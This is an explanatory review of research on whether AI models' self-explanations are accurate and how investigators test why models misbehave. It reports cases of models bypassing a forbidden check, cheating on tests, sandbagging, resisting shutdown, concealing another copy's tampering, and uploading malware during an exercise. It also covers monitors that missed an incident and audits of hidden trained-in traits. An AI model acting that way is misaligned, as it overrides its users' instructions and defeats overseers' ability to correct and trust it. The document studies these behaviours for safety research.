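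Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that accurate self-reports can emerge without any training in self-report. They trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character valued an object by a hidden formula,

U = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + p₅a₅,

where the a's are features such as noise and price, scaled from 0 to 1, and the p's are random weights. The model saw only which object each character preferred. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it for the weights and compared its replies with weights inferred from its choices.

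Early in training, the model already chose well, but the two sets of weights had a correlation of only 0.25. Later, its choices had improved slightly and the correlation had risen to 0.83. Common sense about washing machines could not explain this rise, because the weights were random, but it could explain the reasons the stocking shoppers gave. The parts of a model that mattered for its choices also overlapped more with those that mattered for its reports when the reports were accurate, which suggests that choices and reports had a common source. However, among the Qwen3 models, this recovery occurred only in the largest, with 32 billion parameters. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the reverse of what they did.

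Direct training can also help. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B to judge roughly 37,000 of CHIVE's claims about how edits to a prompt would change its behaviour, then tested it on the disputes in which users had stated their own view. Before training, the model always predicted that removing the user's view would change its verdict. After training, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false, although it had not been trained on this task. The trained model also judged new claims from conversations about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript.

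Training models to write full explanations worked less well. After training, when Qwen3-8B was asked why it had answered an exam question as it did, it cited the cue in 59% of the cases where the cue had mattered, up from 9%, but also in 58% of the cases where it had made no difference. The model had learned to mention cues but not to recognize when they mattered, and a test that included only influential cues would have made this look like a large improvement. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B distinguished the cases better, citing the cue in 70% of those where it had mattered and 29% of those where it had not.

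Training also changes the model, so an explanation that was correct before training may be wrong afterwards. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change without a particular cue. The replies it was trained to give were all based on its behaviour before training. A penalty discouraged changes in that behaviour, but some still occurred. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

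The model did more than repeat what it had learned from the explanations in its training. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues also taught it answers to nonsense questions, without explanations. It then correctly stated the effect of removing a hint from those questions 90.5% of the time, while a version that had not learned the answers did no better than chance at predicting that effect. Training the model on explanations based on Llama's behaviour also worked, though its accuracy about itself was 69% rather than 88%.

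Nobody knows exactly when this will happen. The effect persisted when 30% of the training explanations were randomly wrong but disappeared at 40%. Yet it also persisted after training on Llama's explanations, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. The task is also easier than most requests for an explanation, because the question names the cue and the model only has to say what it does. *Would this change your answer?* cites a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only two on ordinary exam questions.

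### Using a self-explanation as a hypothesis

A model's reports about itself can sometimes contain accurate information that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. The clearest cases involve narrow questions and special training. When a user asks an ordinary model why it did something, the reply is at best slightly more informative than a good outsider's guess, and it may omit a cause that the outsider would spot. Asking is still a quick way to get possible explanations, and Li and colleagues recommend checking them against experiments or the model's internals whenever the stakes are high.

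A good way to begin is to ask the model for several possible causes of its answer and, for each one, a change to the prompt that should alter the answer. Another model can make its own list from the same transcript. Agreement between the lists is weak confirmation, because both models may be relying on the same common sense. Testing the changes on which they disagree is more useful. The observer should also test features that neither list mentions, such as the order of the options, because explanations tend to leave out causes that do not sound like reasons.

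In one case from *Would this change your answer?*, a user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show in the list, every time, and wrote in its chain of thought that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, about as often as if it were picking two shows at random. If fame was the reason for the choice, the show's position should not have mattered. Moving an obscure show to the top would test whether the first position alone is enough.

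## Finding out why a model misbehaved

Investigators can also propose and test causes when they suspect that a motive led a model to do something alarming. Suppose an AI company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model thought the code was slowing the program down, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. But if the model was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive safeguards. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which uses this example, calls this kind of investigation model forensics.

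### Misalignment and mistakes

In the post's terms, a bad action is misalignment if the model knew it violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. When researchers at Anthropic audit models, they similarly ask whether a model failed to recognise a harm or recognised it and proceeded. An investigator who suspects misalignment therefore has to establish both that the model acted deliberately and that it knew the user would object, because a model that deliberately takes a shortcut, assuming nobody will mind, has made a mistake.

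The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, testers gave Claude Opus 4.5 fake search results that defamed Anthropic, its developer, and the model invented different results. This looked like deception, but the model had mistaken the fake results for a prompt injection, an attempt to hijack a model through text it reads, and it had learned in training to ignore those. The cases show that innocent explanations are worth looking for, but not how common they are, because the post selected the cases to make that point.

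In *Model Incrimination*, the paper that the post accompanies, investigators study such cases by reading the model's chain of thought for possible explanations and then testing what each one predicts. They mostly do this by editing the prompt or the files and tools the model can use. A chain of thought may leave out the real cause, but it can still suggest something worth testing. Few people would have thought of a prompt injection without reading Claude's reasoning. The researcher Rohin Shah therefore argues that even a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about a model would not be enough, because an investigator has to know which questions to ask.

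*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, asks researchers to write down two to five other explanations for a model's behaviour, such as confusion or role-play. Nobody can look up the model's true motive afterwards, so the paper relies on agreement between independent experiments.

### Warnings in a funding email

Aditya and Gerson investigated a model that did something many people would approve of. They asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a surveillance company. One of the company's files showed that 73% of its revenue came from a government agency in Myanmar, which used the product to track an ethnic minority. Nothing in the files suggested what the model should do about this, but it added a warning to the email in 65% of runs.

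In its chain of thought, the model mentioned several possible reasons, including human rights, the law, and the risk to investors. It also often noted that nobody would be checking its work. If any one of these reasons is correct, a particular edit matched to that reason should make warnings less common.

| Change to the prompt or files | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Routine content in place of the surveillance | 0% |
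| Ethically troubling content removed | 35% |
| No mention that people rarely check the work | 51% |
| File says that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| File says that the company's work is legal | 56% |
| Prompt says that a warning would badly damage the company | 64% |
| Several factors removed together | about 3% |

The 0% shows that the model was responding to the surveillance rather than adding warnings to every email. If it had been trying to protect the company, telling it that a warning would do serious damage should have changed its behaviour, but the rate barely moved. Ethical content had the largest effect of any single factor. However, the edit that removed it changed what the company tracked from people to vehicles, which probably also made the investment less likely to end in a scandal, so some of the 30-point drop may reflect concern for investors.

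The company's country mattered only after the researchers had removed other factors. In the original prompt, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate from 65% to 59%, which could easily be chance. With several other factors removed, the difference was still small, at 18% for Myanmar and 13% for Sweden. When the researchers also removed a cue that the company was misrepresenting its work, the rate was 19% for Myanmar and 3% for Sweden. That cue had apparently given the model enough reason to warn investors wherever the company was based. An investigator who tested the country only in the original prompt would have wrongly concluded that it had no effect.

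The researchers also changed who would receive the email. The model added a warning in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 65% for new investors and 56% for a company that wanted to buy the business. The rate was only 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model was mainly protecting readers who had money at stake, because a purely ethical objection to surveillance should have produced similar rates for all recipients.

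The low rate for landlords is weak evidence for this, since even a person appalled by the surveillance might not bring it up in a letter about rent. The rates for the reporter and the regulator are more informative, because both could do something about the abuse. But the model may have been reluctant to give a confidential legal file to outsiders, which would also explain why it warned the board most often. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could make the file public and see whether the model warns the reporter more often.

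The model gave different accounts of its motives depending on how it was asked. When it had to justify its edits in an audit note, it cited investor protection in 100% of the runs with a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. When the researchers asked it to rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which agrees better with the experiments. When they asked whether it had warned investors in order to protect them or because investors could hold the company to account, it chose protection all 70 times. That agrees with the researchers' reading of the recipient results, but the model may have picked the more natural account of a warning it had already given.

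### A forbidden shortcut

The funding email shows how to work out which considerations influence a model's behaviour, but not how to tell whether a model knows it is doing wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case that raises this question. Investigators asked Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, to set up an automatic check on a code library and then save its changes. The check blocks saving while the code contains certain errors, and the library was already full of them. The model could either fix them all or bypass the check, and the prompt forbade bypassing it. The model did so anyway in 13% of runs.

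The model's chain of thought often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", which suggested laziness. It also contained rationalisations, such as the claim that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The investigators tested three explanations for the behaviour by checking the predictions each one made.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort | Fewer errors to fix will mean fewer workarounds | The rate fell smoothly |
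| The model wrongly thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the situation as an outsider, it will sometimes advise leaving them | It never did |
| The model knows the user would object | After a workaround, it will try to prevent a reviewer from noticing | No sign of this |

The investigators tested the third prediction by letting Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine. Only a broad review would catch the workaround. If Kimi had been trying to hide the workaround, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after using it than after fixing the errors honestly, but it did not. The investigators concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

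The evidence for laziness is good because that explanation predicted a gradual change, which many rival explanations would not. But a longer list of errors is harder to fix as well as more tedious, so a model that doubted its own ability might also give up more often as the list grew. Testing the model separately on a few very difficult errors and on many trivial ones would help to distinguish the two explanations.

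A model that gives the right advice as an outsider may still have misjudged the situation while it was working, so its advice is weaker evidence against an honest mistake than it seems. The advice shows what the model can recognise, which may differ from what it recognised at the time. Aditya and Gerson saw such a gap when they asked the same model to find a secret number from unreliable hints. It often cheated by opening the file that contained the answer. Asked afterwards whether this was legitimate, it said yes about 80% of the time, but it never said yes when they described the same action as someone else's.

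The missing cover-up is even weaker evidence. The model may have suspected a test, or it may not have understood that a narrow review would hide the workaround. It might also have known that it was breaking the rules but been unwilling to deceive anyone. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, often broke rules openly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that it cheated in 83 of 120 coding tasks by rewriting its solution to pass a faulty test. In 70 of those, it explained the problem and asked the team to correct the test.

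The absence of a cover-up is only weak evidence that a model doesn't know it is misbehaving. Suppose an investigator initially sees a 20% chance that the model knows, and thinks that half of all models that know would choose the narrow review. If the model shows no preference for it, the chance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. Repeating the test a thousand times would not lower it much further if the wording confuses the model every time. Running the test on a model deliberately trained to hide its misconduct would help more. If that model also failed to choose the narrow review, the test could not detect a cover-up.

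### Models that resist being shut down

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, had models solve a series of easy maths problems. After the third, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported early results from 100 runs per model in which the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's Codex-mini sabotaged it in 12 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models all complied.

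The models had two conflicting instructions, because a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the maths. They might have resisted because they wanted to survive or because they were trying to finish the task. A model that cares about surviving should resist even after its work is done, and should resist more if the shutdown will destroy it. If the model is only trying to finish its task, it should comply once the task is over, or once the user makes clear that the shutdown matters more.

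Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested these predictions in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of the following situations.

| Situation | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing a shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
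| Told the same, and that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including attempts to submit answers early or save them. The 7% compliance rate therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Their clearest instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which never resisted in 500 runs of each version.

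Gemini's chain of thought supported the same explanation. When Gemini failed to comply with an instruction to allow the shutdown, it wrote that it had to complete its task or save its progress. In 89% of these cases, its chain of thought also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. One investigator compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing.

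Clearer instructions could also have suppressed a desire to survive without removing its cause. The last row of the table doesn't rule this out, because the model was still following an instruction when it shut down. The experiments do show that any such desire was too weak to override a clear instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that the model may still have a mild preference for survival, and say that this set-up is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

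Palisade replied that clear instructions do not always prevent resistance. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, it tried a series of increasingly forceful prompts, and in the last it told the models that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. In February 2026, Palisade reported that explicit instructions also reduced but did not eliminate resistance in simulated trials of a model controlling a robot.

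Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their version of the experiment and confirmed that these worked less well than their own. Their prompt also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes thought it should accept the shutdown by doing nothing. This instruction could explain part of the difference for Gemini under their strict definition of compliance, but it does not explain why OpenAI's models sabotaged the shutdown in Palisade's tests.

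An instruction that seems clear to a person may still be ambiguous to a model. Gerson and Aditya describe a maths test in which DeepSeek R1 read in a document that scoring above 50% would lead to retraining instead of release. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looked like self-preservation, but its chain of thought showed that it often took the document as an instruction to do badly. Two thorough rewrites of the prompt and document reduced the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. Only adding a sentence saying that the goal was an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability left the rate at 34.9%, because R1 acknowledged the sentence and then found reasons not to follow it. If a model still resists after one clarification, that is therefore weak evidence of self-preservation.

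Palisade can also explain its results without such a desire. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* says that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. Both groups therefore think the models resist largely to finish their work. The groups disagree more about how easily instructions can prevent this resistance and how much it should worry us.

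Critics of the DeepMind study argue that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the behaviour people have long feared. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody turns the system off, so a system could resist in every task it receives without valuing its own survival. One of the investigators replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If it comes from the prompt, users can also specify there that shutdown takes priority, whereas a goal that the model carries from one situation to another may be much harder to override. Specifying this in the prompt only helps if users anticipate the conflict and word the instruction effectively.

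### A stated belief that nothing was real

Gemini's doubts about the shutdown message helped explain its behaviour, but a model's stated belief can also be an excuse. In 2026, Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models attacked real systems. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the internet it was using was a simulation.

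Anthropic first reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

One reason was a comparison between Mythos 5 and fresh copies of it. When the copies saw each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. Part of this gap arose because the copies were asked directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model didn't address that question in 27% of its steps. But silence doesn't explain the whole gap, because the model described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its steps.

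Investigators also replayed the incident up to various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it decided to upload the software, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% within 200 more steps and later to almost zero, even as evidence grew that the internet was real. Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers that it was told were private notes.

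The most direct test was to add signs that the target was real. If the model was attacking because it thought nothing was real, these should have made it stop. When investigators added them just before it committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

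A model can say that a target *might* be real while thinking it very unlikely, so these results do not show that the model secretly knew the truth. When one investigator asked for a number, the model put the chance at 5%. It lowered its estimate to 2% or less when asked why it was continuing despite that chance. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being dishonest, and concluded that it had interpreted the evidence with bias and been reckless about possible harm. The case is hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake, because a model can avoid realising that it is doing harm by explaining away the evidence.

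The model's own recent actions may have made it more likely to continue, regardless of what it believed about the internet. When investigators reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An explanation based only on the model's stated belief would have missed this effect, and so would a program that judged the model by its reasoning. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have overlooked the incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

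### Whether models have motives at all

Looking for a model's motive may be a mistake if the model has no coherent motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits much of this objection to Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. A model might have a belief while writing one word but not while writing the next. One part of its network might drive an action that another part represents as wrong. The helpful character a chatbot presents to users may also be unaware of influences from the underlying language model, so a single act of blackmail might reveal little about how that character would behave elsewhere.

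Kimi K2 Thinking's search for the secret number gives the objection some support. Whether the model cheated depended heavily on how its chain of thought began. When Aditya and Gerson had it continue from different opening paragraphs, it cheated in 65% of runs with one opening and 38% with another. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) contrasts systematic pursuit of the wrong goal with failures that serve no goal. It separates a model's errors into bias (errors that consistently go in one direction) and variance (errors that differ between attempts). A motive is a natural explanation for bias but a poor one for variance.

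The post replies by defining motives as simple, easily described factors that help explain behaviour across many situations, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance. On this definition, Kimi is lazy if "it avoids effort" predicts what it does both in this task and in others, even if no single part of the network corresponds to laziness.

This makes claims about motives testable, and some hold up fairly well. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had secretly made a test too easy so that nobody could use the results to develop weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering 46.9% of the time, but only 7.4% of the time when the note came from a human whistleblower. In its chain of thought, R1 often argued that it should be consistent with its earlier self. The same pattern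 appeared when the copy had other reasons for tampering, such as preventing surveillance, so a wish for consistency explained more than one case.

The explanation did not account for everything. R1 concealed the tampering much less often when the researchers deleted the sentence "I hope you understand why I did this" from the note. DeepSeek V3.2, a related model, was more willing to protect the earlier copy for some reasons and the whistleblower for others. The researchers said they would have little confidence in predicting what it would do with a new combination. If a motive explains the model's behaviour under only one wording of a note, it is hardly simpler than a list of what the model did.

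The reply also works better for motives than for knowledge, and telling misalignment from a mistake depends on what the model knew. Suppose part of a model registers that the user would object while another part carries out the action. The model may then seem to know this in one test but not in another, as when Kimi K2 Thinking defended its own cheating but condemned the same act by someone else. An investigator could reasonably report both answers, because there may be no single fact about what the model knew.

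## Checking an explanation against the system's internals

An investigator with white-box access to a model can look for the computation that produced an answer instead of inferring it from the model's behaviour. Sometimes this shows that an explanation is wrong even though it fits the behaviour perfectly.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. That is the method schools teach, but the model's activations showed that it had used a different one. One group of activations estimated the size of the answer by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get roughly 92. In parallel, another group worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model then combined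 the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Correct sums alone could not reveal this, because both methods give the same answer every time. Mistakes would be more informative, since someone who forgets to carry the 1 will answer 85, while someone who overestimates the rough size might answer 105. But a model that adds well makes few mistakes. Asking the model how it adds doesn't help either. It probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add by being trained to get sums right, so its explanation may not match its method.

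The researchers used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*. It replaces parts of the model with more readable parts trained to imitate them, then traces how the readable parts affect one another. Because this surrogate model could misrepresent the original, the researchers tested their account by changing activations in the original model. The "6 plus 9" activations also appeared when the model completed the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers swapped in the activations for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as predicted.

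Not every such test succeeded. The researchers also traced how the model declines questions about unfamiliar people. By their account, activating the model's "unknown name" features should have been enough to stop it from naming Michael Jordan's sport, but it was not.

Tracing also changed the explanation of a safety failure. A user asked the model to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make one. The model wrote "BOMB", began to answer, and refused only in the next sentence. The trace suggested that it had produced the letters separately, without representing the whole word until it had written it. Even then, it did not connect the word with the request for instructions. The researchers could get the model to refuse immediately by activating the features for making a bomb at that point. From the output alone, the model might seem to have understood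 the request, decided to help and then changed its mind.

### How much internal readings improve predictions

These cases show what white-box access can reveal, but not how often it helps. *Pando*'s 720 models with known rules allow a fairer test, and Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal reading could add. Let D be the examples of the model's behaviour, V the model's own explanation, X a new input, Y the model's output for it, and W the internal reading. With W, the best possible accuracy rises by at most

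√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

Let I be the information that a reading of the system's internals gives about the output beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input already give. The reading can raise accuracy by at most √(I/2). If the model has already explained its rule correctly and completely, I is zero and no reading can help. To raise accuracy by five percentage points, a reading must carry at least 0.005 nats of this information, or about 0.007 bits.

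This limit applies only to a perfect predictor. An internal reading may help a real observer just by drawing attention to something they overlooked in the examples. A tool can therefore look useful even when the observer could have learned as much by asking the model or studying its answers more carefully.

To control for this, Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to give true reasons for their answers, a third to give false reasons based on fields that the rule ignored, and a third to give no reasons. GPT-5.1 then wrote a rule for each model from ten examples, either alone or with the model's explanation or the output of one internal tool. The main tools work as follows:

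- Gradients measure how much a slight change in the numbers representing a field would shift the model between yes and no.
- Relevance patching, a related method, assigns each field a share of the credit for the answer.
- The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer directly into words, as if that layer were the last.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a small number of features from a long list, each with a label.
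- Circuit tracing follows the computation through a readable replacement, as in the addition example.

The table shows how accurately the resulting rules predicted the models' answers to new inputs.

| Information added to the ten examples | Models that give true reasons | Models that give no reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
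| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool when those reasons were true, but slightly worse than using the examples alone when they were false. Averaged over the three groups, gradients added about three points and relevance patching about five. The other tools gave no reliable benefit.

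Gradients did better because they measure what the answer depends on. The other tools mostly show what the model represents, and a model can represent a car's colour without using it to decide whether to buy the car. Zhong and colleagues checked this by examining why each tool scored some fields higher than others. Whether a field was in the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, 19% for gradients and only 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens's scores depended much more on which field was being scored, whatever the rule. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly urge care about what the mere presence of information in a network can show.

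Relevance patching was much better at finding the right fields than at improving predictions. For four-field rules, it raised a combined score for naming the right fields and avoiding wrong ones from 34% to 57%. Accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%, because the ten examples still left out many combinations of values. Rule search, which is given the form of the rule but uses nothing from inside the model, averaged 76% to 79% in the three groups, nearly as high as relevance patching.

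Better use of the same tools may not help much. A coding agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the rule writer, and its best version was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching.

Some of the tools may have failed because of how the models were trained. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that *Pando*'s models had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. They trained new models on 80 of the same rules, using a method that kept the new models closer to the original model. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tool that fails on a damaged model may still work on an ordinary one.

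### Predicting the effects of edits

*Would this change your answer?* tested tools for reading a model's internals on behaviour that nobody had planted. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated the chance that an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. CHIVE had already run these edits, so the researchers knew the answers. In some trials, Claude could also consult one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in sentences).

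The researchers scored the estimates by how often Claude rated a true claim as more likely than a false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, Claude scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder, 0.810 with the activation oracle and 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder. The tools also didn't help with a second model, or when GPT-5.5 made the predictions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made them, the natural-language autoencoder lowered its score from 0.793 to 0.654.

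The tools did affect Claude's verdicts. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude changed its verdict on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that did not, usually to predict no effect. This raised its accuracy from 74% to 81% on edits that did not matter, but lowered it from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

The tools rarely identified causes. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but linked them causally for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered. Claude still had to guess at causes from what appeared together, much as an observer without white-box access would.

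Sometimes the descriptions supported the wrong guess. For the Twitch channel "xqc", the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Claude concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc for his fame instead of copying a default setting. Claude's estimate of the chance that changing the default would matter fell from 56% to 32%, which made its prediction wrong when it had been right. In another case, the descriptions revealed an association that Gemma had memorised, and Claude corrected its prediction.

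The test excluded tools that change activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment. The task is also artificial, since anyone who can query the model can try the edit. Internal tools would be more valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model silently suspected it was being tested. A tool that fails on questions with known answers is hard to trust on questions like these, although the two kinds of question may depend on different kinds of information.

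### Finding traits that models hide

Internal tools have done better in auditing games, where investigators try to discover a trait that someone has trained a model to hide. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Three of the four teams discovered the model's hidden objective, to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored.

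People cannot repeat an investigation once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku questioned 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden traits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these traits. Haiku made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right. Using ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

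The effect of internal tools depended on how the models had been trained. The tools raised Haiku's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their trait from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference when the models had learned the trait from sample conversations instead. They lowered success by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

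The best tools worked without activations. In the most successful one, another language model wrote the openings of many different texts for the hidden-trait model to continue. This tool raised Haiku's overall success rate to 58.0%. In one group of models, Haiku found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with each of two black-box tools.

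Haiku sometimes failed to use good internal evidence. One model secretly wrote programs that passed tests by storing the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming contests, but Haiku kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool altered activations to make the models more honest, but they often claimed to have faults they did not have. Haiku followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

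*Would this change your answer?* offers a reason why internal tools help more with hidden traits than with ordinary behaviour. Training a model on a narrow trait can make a concept appear in its activations when nothing in the conversation suggests it. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, for example, an investigator can look for an unmentioned concept that is active at the start of its reply. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so the investigator has to work out which of many visible features matters. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models that develop a trait during ordinary training.

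Even when researchers plant the trait to be found, no tool works in every case. Wang and colleagues trained 163 medical models to be biased by a patient's race, gender or age. Tools for examining the models' internals helped an AI investigator discover the racial bias, but one of them made it worse at discovering the age bias. Without these tools, the investigator did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their chain of thought (a correlation of 0.79).

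### Putting activations into words

Natural-language autoencoders are appealing because anyone can read their output, but they also confabulate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first turns an activation, h, into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. If ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation, the pair's score is

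1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers first trained the describing model on summaries of texts to make its descriptions readable. The model kept this style and filled its descriptions with invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. This resembles how the patients fill gaps in memory with plausible details, except that the describing model has access to the activation it describes.

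Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the texts that had produced the activations. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were also more reliable. The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and reconstructed the activation after each deletion. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results varied too much to identify which individual claims were false. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made little difference to the reconstruction, so the two models did not seem to be using a hidden code.

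The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affected behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 usually completed a rhyme about grabbing a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's own activations. The rhyme then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

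This might only show that adding activations related to mice makes a model write about mice. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered Claude's activations to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so.

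In one case, the training data confirmed the explanation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found questions that had been translated into English without their answers.

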